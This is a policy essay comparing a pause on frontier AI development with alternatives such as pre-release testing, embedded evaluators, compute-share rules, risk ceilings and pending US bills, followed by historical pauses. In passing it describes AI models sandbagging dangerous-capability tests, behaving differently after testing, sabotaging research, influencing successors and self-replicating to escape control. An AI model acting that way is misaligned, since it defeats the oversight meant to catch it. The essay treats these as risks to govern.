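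A fair comparison of a pause with regulation judges both as governments would probably run them, but people on both sides often idealise the policy they prefer. Advocates may compare a global pause that every country obeys with regulation as it often turns out, with too few inspectors and tests that companies have lobbied to weaken. Opponents may compare a pause that China ignores with regulation by expert assessors whom nobody can bribe or mislead. In an invented example, a pause would have a net gain of 4 points if it went to plan and 1 point as governments would probably run it, while mandatory testing would have net gains of 3 and 1.2 points. An advocate who compares 4 with 1.2 concludes that the pause is far better, and an opponent who compares 1 with 3 concludes the opposite. The fair comparison is 1 with 1.2, which slightly favours testing.

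Amodei comes close to the opponents' mistake of comparing a realistic pause with an idealized alternative. He rejects a pause partly because he considers it infeasible, but says of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Supporters of a pause make the opposite mistake when they say that a leaky pause doesn't count as one.

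In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which would let governments speed development up or slow it down as needed, but admits that many mechanisms for pacing are flawed and expects policymakers to adopt one of those if nobody prepares a better one.

### Testing models and watching developers

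The most familiar alternative is to require that each model be tested before release. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. A government agency or licensed private organisations would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

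Testing causes fairly little delay because, apart from the time the tests take, it holds back only the models that fail. It works well against misuse, since most criminals can't use a model until a company releases it. It protects less against loss of control, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months, and a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Companies could also cheat by making a model do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project worries about this, but thinks auditors could probably detect it by giving the model extra training on the same tasks.

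Embedded evaluators would see problems earlier because they can follow a model's training as it happens. They are outside experts who work within a company, with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety promises.

Evaluators mainly supply information, so they reduce the danger only if the company, or somebody with power over it, acts on what they find. They are also the alternative closest to general adoption. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic already works with evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has an obvious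 reason not to be too critical.

### Rules about how developers use compute

A government could also regulate how companies use their chips rather than the models themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that a frontier developer should use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Companies would have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI, because otherwise work done for customers could help train the next model. The safety share could start at 5 percent, so that companies would do little harm if they secretly used all of it to improve their models.

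Dean and Larsen would cap capability research directly. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Some of the benefit of a pause may be available without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that moves extra computing power from customers to safety research and still develops new models on schedule. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months' worth. No other rule that Gan tested within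 the same limit on lost services lowered the chance by more than about one further percentage point, even if it also slowed capability research.

The option of moving computing power from customers to safety research weakens the case for a pause, because it removes much of the danger without giving a rival time to catch up. But this result depends on the same guess about how productive safety research is as Gan's other results, and in that model a year's pause with extra safety research removes considerably more risk. It may also be better to take the computing power from capability research. Gan finds that once capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, doing so hurts customers less, even though it delays new models. At least one frontier lab may be past that point, since its accounts for 2026 show that serving paying customers took no more than 27 percent of its compute spending.

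A third kind of rule limits which models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. This lag would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. The public would also normally get a new model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more warning. The rule would have little effect if AI hardly speeds up research, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself lose little by accepting it.

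A cap on AI R&D compute slows development immediately, while a deployment lag slows it most later, when models are improving fastest. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

Even a rule that doesn't mention compute needs good records of it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using chips that nobody monitors. For example, a company that promised not to use its newest model for research could still do so in an unmonitored data centre.

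Slower development may set the United States back less than people fear. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. If so, the United States could slow down and then speed up again quickly. The argument supports a short pause as well as slower development, but it is weaker if export controls fail and China gets the chips it needs.

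### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, because it regards slower progress as only a rough substitute for the reduced danger people want. Under its preferred system, several outside organisations would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

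A company would then have a reason to do anything that made its work safer. It might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, pay for better monitoring, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor. It could also move ahead quickly when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that such a system could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, but this depends heavily on how long development takes. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month, the total risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slower pace stretched development to 30 months, the total would be about 60 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, the average risk for each company would have to fall to about 0.6 percent a month.

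The AI Futures Project calls even 1 percent "enormously high". The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed 1 percent limit, spread over the hours in a month, is about 14,000 times as high, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

The larger problem is that assessors may not be able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit is much harder to abuse this way because it is the same for everyone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these weaknesses and also doubts that a monthly limit would encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

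### What a regulator would know in advance

Gan uses the risk model described earlier to compare six rules, including two kinds of pause. The rules differ in what a regulator can promise and what it must be able to observe.

| Rule | What it fixes | What stays uncertain | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | The division of compute, and so the dates of new models | How far the safety research lowers the risk | How companies classify their compute, and whether they publish the safety research |
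| Pause with all compute serving customers | The length of the stop | Whether researchers learn enough without compute of their own | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with extra safety research | The length of the stop | How far the extra research lowers later risk | That capability research has stopped and the safety work is genuine |
| Lag on models used for research | The age of the models that help with research | Whether delay late in development helps or harms | Which model the researchers use |
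| Safety share taken from customers | The original dates of new models | How far the extra research lowers the risk | How companies classify their compute, and whether they publish the safety research |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | The highest risk allowed | How long development takes | The risk itself |

A regulator who chooses a ceiling therefore commits to a level of danger and accepts whatever delay results. In Gan's example, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A country with a one-year lead over its rival could not keep that commitment if the research were less productive than assumed. The other rules make the dates predictable but leave the level of danger uncertain.

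Gan also tests four of these rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause with extra safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling can lower it slightly more, by up to 74 points, but can also raise it by up to 24. The effect of a lag ranges from a 36-point decrease to a 12-point increase.

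Like a late pause, the ceiling and the lag can backfire because they add time mainly when companies are already running dangerous models. They work best if better models make safety research much more productive. In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, the lag adds 16.8 points of risk and the minimum shares add 5.4, while a safety share taken from customers leaves the risk unchanged.

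The similar results for minimum shares and a pause with safety research suggest that a full stop matters less than early, well-funded safety work. The choice between the two then depends more on enforcement. Confirming that nobody is training models is easier than checking that companies use exactly 5 percent of their compute to improve them, although a pause that includes safety research needs some of the same checks.

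### Liability and resilience

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it without a regulator telling them how. It works best for damage that victims can prove and companies can afford. The Hugging Face break-in is a good example because it had an identifiable victim and a limited loss.

Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can lose only what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is $10 billion, a hundredth as much. And if everyone dies, nobody is left to sue. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but argues that safety needs regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

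Resilience means limiting the damage from dangerous AI, whoever builds it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for it in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades, because people and businesses take a long time to adopt even very useful inventions. They also think restrictions on AI are hard to enforce as the knowledge to build it spreads. Restrictions might also, they say, make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies, so that a single failure would affect everyone.

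One alternative to a pause is to put defences where attacks happen. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and web browsers have more information and already stop many phishing attacks. Software companies can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them, and public health agencies can watch for new diseases whether or not AI helped create them.

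Unlike a long pause, most of these measures are worth having even if AI proves less dangerous than people fear. They would do much less against a superintelligence that people can't control, since resilience depends on surviving the initial harm. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative and expect ordinary methods such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes to keep AI under control. Someone who accepts a serious risk of losing control rejects part of their argument, but may still want the defences against misuse.

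Many organisations would also not repair their systems in time if a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, as Amodei fears. A delay can give them more time. Anthropic used the delay in its training run partly to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

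### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's plans have become stricter over the past six months. In September he added three steps to the testing he had proposed in June. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already committed to doing. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

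In November, Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Testing and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. He also said federal law should mainly be a minimum that states are free to exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

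One way to set the speed limit is to require a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, though it says it may lengthen the wait. Both periods are far shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggests. In Gan's model, a lag has to be 21 months to delay development by a year. Fourteen days may be enough for some extra tests, but it will hardly slow development.

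In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. His most important change since then is that he now wants it to be able to block internal training and use as well, if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. He still opposes a general pause, but an official with that power could impose a pause on any company whose work looked too dangerous.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that won't cooperate can put the public at risk. Laws that bind every company would still benefit the leader by making it harder for others to overtake it.

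### The bills before Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The original July version had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the original version's lead sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version.

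Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking under both his bill and Trahan's.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of these proposals. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing new models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

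The SAFE AI Act is therefore the only one of the three with a clear power to slow or stop development itself. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it passed. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, which is a weaker power because a company that can't sell a model may still use it to build a stronger one. Unlike the bill from Sanders and Casar, none of the three would order a pause.

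Most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be July 2028, when AI may already be able to automate software engineering. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor quoted by Stanton, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override him is unlikely.

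### A pause and four alternatives

The next table rates a one-year American pause and four alternatives as ways to prevent a loss of control. The ratings are rough judgements of how well each would probably work if the government tried it now.

| Remedy | Effectiveness | Cost | Feasibility | Reversibility | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause with extra safety research | High if it starts early, but it can do harm if models are already dangerous | Medium, because better models arrive later | Low, because Trump opposes a slowdown | Medium, because officials can lift it but chips accumulate | Medium, because stopped training is easy to see but genuine safety work is not |
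| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Medium to high, if the safety research is productive | Medium, because new models arrive later | Medium, because companies could try a small safety share first | High, because regulators can change the percentages | Medium to high, because auditors need complete compute records |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Uncertain, because it could do the most good or add risk | Uncertain, because the delay could last years | Low for now, because nobody can estimate the risk precisely | High, because regulators can change the limit | Very high, because assessors must judge the risk itself |
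| Testing before release, with power to block | Medium to low, because it misses dangers inside the company | Low, because it mainly delays models that fail | Medium, because all three bills include a form of it but Trump may veto them | Medium, because officials can unblock a model but can't always recall one | High, because the tests must reveal hidden behaviour |
| Resilience | Low, though much higher against misuse | Low to medium, because most defences are useful anyway | High, because many organisations can start alone | High, because they can stop or change the work | Low, because defenders mainly need to know the likely attacks |

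Several of these measures would make a pause work better. A pause is mainly meant to allow time for safety research. Embedded evaluators and audited compute records help companies prove they have stopped, and tests can help determine when they should restart. Resilience measures protect people from the models that remain in use.

A government that effectively enforced either a limit on capability research or a strict risk ceiling would gain little from a separate pause. The limit would amount to a pause if regulators allowed no such research, and the ceiling would stop development whenever the risk exceeded it.

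The AI Futures Project suggests using these measures in sequence. A pause would come first, as a stopgap, because companies could obey it with almost no preparation. Either minimum compute shares or a lag would follow, and then a risk ceiling once capable assessors exist. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would let American development resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

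A pause that lasts until a better remedy is ready has a clearer purpose than one that ends on a fixed date. But if the assessors never become good enough, the government must either extend the pause indefinitely or let development restart without competent assessors.

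## Whether to stop now, at an agreed warning sign, or not at all

People who agree that a pause could be the best remedy can still disagree about when to start it. Decker's claim that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years is an objection to stopping in 2026, but someone who accepts it could consistently support stopping in 2029. Irving (2026) argues for pausing now in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome.

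### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. A town that is unsure whether to clear an old forest for farmland can still clear it next year, but once it does, it can't put the forest back. So waiting has some value even if farming looks slightly better today, as long as the town will learn something useful in the meantime.

Supporters and opponents of a pause can both appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping future choices open. A developer can't take back a system that has escaped human control. But a pause may also be hard to undo if investors leave or lawmakers never lift a ban, and anyone who dies during the pause will never receive the benefits it delayed.

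Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Building it brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40 on average, which is better than never building it. Waiting a year reduces the gain by 5 percent. The table shows the value of waiting if the developer builds the system after a year unless research has shown it to be dangerous.

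| What a year of research reveals | Average value of waiting | Chance of never restarting that would cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 | Waiting is already worse |
| Half of all dangerous systems | 60.5 | 34% |
| Every dangerous system | 85.5 | 53% |

On these figures, waiting is better than building now as long as researchers learn a fair amount during the pause and it will probably end. Someone who accepts the same estimate of the danger should still build now if they expect little from safety research or think a pause would very likely become permanent.

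### The case for waiting for a warning sign

A conditional pause is meant to keep some of this option value without stopping yet. Its supporters made their case in 2023, when the main alternative was a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4. A later pause would give researchers stronger models to study. It might also last longer, because evidence of danger should get easier for outsiders to understand as models improve, and governments that have seen it should accept a longer pause. In the meantime, people would learn from experience how criminals misuse AI and what helps against them.

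A conditional pause should also be easier to agree on. Most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies can commit to the pause without stopping anything they already do. The main drawbacks are that it is harder to explain to the public, that companies have more details to exploit, and that the warning sign might not appear in time.

Some of these advantages have shrunk since 2023, because researchers already have much stronger models to study. Delaying a pause also improves it only up to a point. In Gan's model, a pause that begins when models are already dangerous adds risk.

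In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues would set conservative limits now rather than wait, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities and waiting risks passing a catastrophic threshold. They also think the stop has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, somebody could cause a catastrophe just by running it, so governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. That would take more invasive measures than a limit on training. If the model could do AI research, it might also find more efficient algorithms, which would offset restrictions on hardware.

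Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Governments might have almost no warning that such a jump had made a limit too loose, whereas steady improvement would give them plenty. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and countries that now probably have no large secret AI facilities may start to build them.

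These arguments are strong against a warning sign that appears late, but weaker against one that appears early. The draft agreement's own compute limit works something like a trigger, and inspectors can check it before a training run starts. In exchange for that certainty, the limit may stop many harmless models. Frontier developers passed it years ago, so anyone who adopts it as a warning sign in effect favours stopping now.

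### What a usable warning sign would need

An agreed warning sign has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose that models' performance on some dangerous task doubles every four months, and that it takes eight months to halt development. The parties then have to set the warning sign at a quarter of the dangerous level. If performance starts doubling every two months, the same sign gives them only four months. Developers expect this kind of acceleration once AI automates AI research, so a warning sign that would leave enough time at today's pace may leave too little by the time models reach it.

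The calculation also assumes that someone knows the dangerous level, but the parties would have to guess it and add a margin for error. One possible trigger is autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. The parties might agree to stop when a model can complete 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability, and to restart only when its developer has good evidence that it won't escape. A lower threshold would reduce the chance of missing a danger but increase the chance of stopping unnecessarily.

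Autonomous replication is a fairly good warning sign because it is obviously connected to losing control, and testers can measure the separate steps before any model can do all of them. But it covers only some dangers. A model that can't copy itself might still help someone design a pathogen, so the parties would need several signs and a rule that any one of them is enough to trigger a pause. They would also need outside testers whom neither a developer nor a model could easily mislead.

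An agreement to pause at a warning sign must also be in force before the sign appears. Major laws often take years to pass and treaties can take a decade, so a promise to negotiate once a model fails its tests offers very little protection. The agreement has to specify what must stop and who decides whether the sign has appeared. If it only requires a meeting, competing companies will use the meeting to argue about whether the test result was real.

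The Hugging Face break-in was a warning that nobody had agreed how to interpret. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, jefftk (2026) considers it a bad sign about both the state of alignment and how careful developers are. Decker, writing months after the break-in, said that AI is nowhere close to killing everyone. OpenAI paused its training, but no common rule required its competitors to do the same. If they had named such a break-in beforehand as a trigger for pausing, they would have found it much harder to carry on.

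Irving doubts that more evidence will settle the argument. He offers his 50 percent as a sign of how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, not as a precise estimate, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He may be too pessimistic, since the incidents of 2026 did change some minds, including Amodei's. But if he is partly right, an agreement to stop at a warning sign has to bind people who still don't believe in the danger when the sign appears. A government could bind them by law, but companies that had only made promises to one another could leave the agreement.

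### Which mistake would be worse

Since nobody can time a pause perfectly, it matters whether stopping too much would be worse than stopping too little. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks the answer is obvious. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI unintentionally, which she considers the smaller mistake. She also thinks the risk of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could benefit them so much. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

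This is persuasive if bad rules err on the side of delay, but a failed pause can also add danger. The comparison with fire assumes that the danger is already certain and immediate, which people like Decker deny.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes nearly the opposite argument, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would probably have that result. In this account, only two basic forces drive AI forward. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and the other is the growth of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, investors would be slow to return, and AI would enter a "winter" in which only Moore's law was left.

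The argument about investment is better evidence that a restart would be slow than that a pause would become permanent. Chips would keep improving, so restarting would become cheaper each year. AI funding also fell during the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s and recovered when the technology improved. The sums were far smaller then, so this is only mild reassurance. Opponents of a pause also can't easily combine this argument with the fear of compute overhang, because the less investors spend on chips during a pause, the less unused computing power there will be to cause a sudden jump afterwards.

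A pause could also become permanent through politics. Lawmakers might repeatedly extend a temporary ban, or set a safety standard that nobody can meet. If developers must prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, they may fail for decades, because nobody knows how. People who fear for their jobs might want to keep the ban even after researchers solve the safety problem.

Germany's experience with nuclear power suggests that a temporary pause can become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government announced a three-month moratorium and shut its oldest reactors. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Germans had not forgotten what nuclear power was for, so remembering a technology's purpose, Grace's reason for expecting a restart, is not enough to ensure one. But Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had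 already decided once to phase out its reactors, so the moratorium probably sped up the phase-out more than it caused it. Moratoriums on other technologies have ended quickly.

Some opponents add that, as algorithms improve, governments could maintain an indefinite pause only with extreme surveillance. This is a serious objection to attempting one, but it is also a reason to doubt that the pause would be permanent, since a ban that gets harder to enforce every year is likely to fail eventually. Opponents can worry about tyranny or about the pause collapsing, but they need to say which they think is more likely.

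How much the chance of a permanent stop should matter depends on how risky it would be to carry on. If *p* is the probability that building superintelligence soon leads to catastrophe, building it soon is better than never building it only when a catastrophe would be less than

*(1 − p) / p*

times as bad as success would be good. At a 2 percent risk the limit is 49, at 10 percent it is 9, and at Irving's 50 percent it is 1. Someone who shares Irving's estimate and thinks extinction would be worse than success would be good should therefore prefer even a permanent stop to carrying on as now. For someone at 2 percent, a permanent stop could be a terrible mistake. Values matter here too, since on the person-affecting view Bostrom's figures favour even a very risky launch over none.

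The obvious way to reduce this risk is through the conditions for restarting. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree on which methods work, when governments can control misuse, and when a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. These conditions are demanding but not impossible to meet. They accept that a halt of about five years might substantially reduce the risk from AI, but they prepare for a longer one in case the problem is harder than that. Leaders could still shorten a long halt if they later decided it was safe, which is itself an appeal to option value. However, this argument works only if those leaders can resist people who want the ban to stay.

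### Whether a false alarm would discredit a later pause

Stopping too early might make people less willing to stop later, even if it does little direct harm. A commenter raised this worry in the 2024 discussion of *AI pause can be the best course of action*. The commenter imagined campaigns failing to stop GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 and nothing terrible happening, and wanted to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger.

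The 2023 letter calling for a pause was something like a false alarm, but it seems to have done little damage to later appeals. It stopped no one, developers released many stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) conclude that the letter now seems premature, because continued scaling has not caused significant harm and has taught people a great deal. They wrote that in early June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Yet more than twice as many people signed the 2025 call for a prohibition as had signed the 2023 letter, and company heads who once ignored such appeals now favour slowing down. They might have moved further without the 2023 letter, but there is little sign of that.

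If AI development were paused and no disaster followed, supporters would say that the pause had worked and critics would say that it had never been necessary. A similar dispute followed the year 2000, when computers kept working partly because programmers had spent years fixing date errors, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. An AI pause would be easier to defend if researchers used it to run experiments and published what they found. Evidence of serious flaws in existing models would help justify the pause even if those flaws had not harmed anyone.

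The commenter's advice also depends on people recognising the right moment when it comes. Scher and colleagues think developers could train a dangerous model before anyone knows it is dangerous, and Irving thinks the main disputes will outlast the chance to act. If they are right, saving credibility for a clear emergency is a bad plan, because the emergency may become clear too late for a pause to help. The credibility argument is more convincing as advice to campaigners about which models to oppose. A movement that calls every new release the last chance will lose people's trust sooner than one that names in advance the abilities it is worried about.

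### Building the tools before deciding

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 took no position on whether or when to stop. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They said that those tools don't currently exist, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

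Developing ways to verify what a rival's chips are doing has option value, because they would be useful for a pause, for pacing or for a conditional agreement, and developing them commits nobody to any of these. That probably explains how people with different aims could sign the same text. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms" and wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved.

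Scher and colleagues want far more than this, but they also think it is essential to have measures ready when world leaders decide to act, because a treaty drafted during a crisis would come too late.

The weakness of the employees' position is that if automated research arrives first, the tools may not be ready until after the period when they were most needed. The statement sets no deadline for the tools and names no sign that would trigger their use, and the signatories' own companies can carry on as before in the meantime. The request makes the most sense for someone who thinks there are still a year or two to spare. For Irving, it would be useful alongside a pause but could not adequately replace one.

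### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, have worked out mathematically what kind of rule suits a technology that nobody yet understands. People can learn about it by scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale the technology back down. Waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

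The model has one company and one regulator. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the benefit or harm grows as the company scales it. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or outright limits.

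An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date, based on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast society would proceed if it controlled the technology itself and had only the regulator's information. The company may scale up to the cap without penalty but never beyond it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how willing it is to take risks. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than to choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The company's private knowledge never makes the result worse, because the company departs from the path only by going slower. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that persuades it to slow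 down would persuade society too.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the rule. Some other rules offer the same guarantee, for example by paying the company to go right up to the cap. But the regulator would later do better by cancelling the payment, since it wants a company with bad news to be free to slow down. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Both results still hold when time also allows people to make the technology safer, as alignment researchers hope to do.

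The guarantee protects society against ignorance about the company but not about AI, so the regulator must still estimate the probability that the technology is bad, which someone who follows maximin need not do. The model also leaves out rival companies and foreign countries, and assumes that the regulator shares society's interests and can enforce the cap perfectly. A real regulator might avoid blame by keeping a cap long after the evidence had become reassuring, which is how many people expect a pause to become permanent.

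Within those limits, the theorems support a rule that responds to evidence over one that ends on a fixed date. They don't support either side on whether to stop now, because a cap could stay level for a year, which is a pause, or stop rising when a model fails a test, which is a conditional pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them, and they suggest that the world may still be some distance from needing any such policy. A government that adopted their rule would still have to judge from the available evidence whether this year's cap should allow any growth.

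## What pauses already carried out have shown

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work several times, and in 2026 two AI companies paused some of their own. These cases give some evidence about whether competitors will stop, how people use the time, and how a pause ends.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins,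 and the other DNA from animal viruses. Most other work could continue.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which gave the halt a task and a rough deadline. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that a few of the experiments should still wait, but that most could go ahead with precautions matched to the suspected danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines for the researchers it funded.

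Berg later said that all scientists had observed the seven-month halt. They followed the later guidelines slightly less consistently. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The Soviet Union was secretly setting up Biopreparat, a programme meant to use the new genetics to develop biological weapons. Biopreparat was probably too new to have done the postponed experiments by February 1975, when the halt ended, but nobody abroad would have known if it had.

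The halt seems to have delayed the field little, since human insulin made by engineered bacteria was on sale by 1982. What it prevented is less clear. The feared accidents never happened, the NIH soon began to relax its rules, and James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt, came to regret it. The most visible benefit was that researchers agreed on precautions while the field was still small.

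### The funding pause on virus research, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two laboratories announced they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics said such work might start a pandemic, though supporters said it would help people prepare for one. In summer 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

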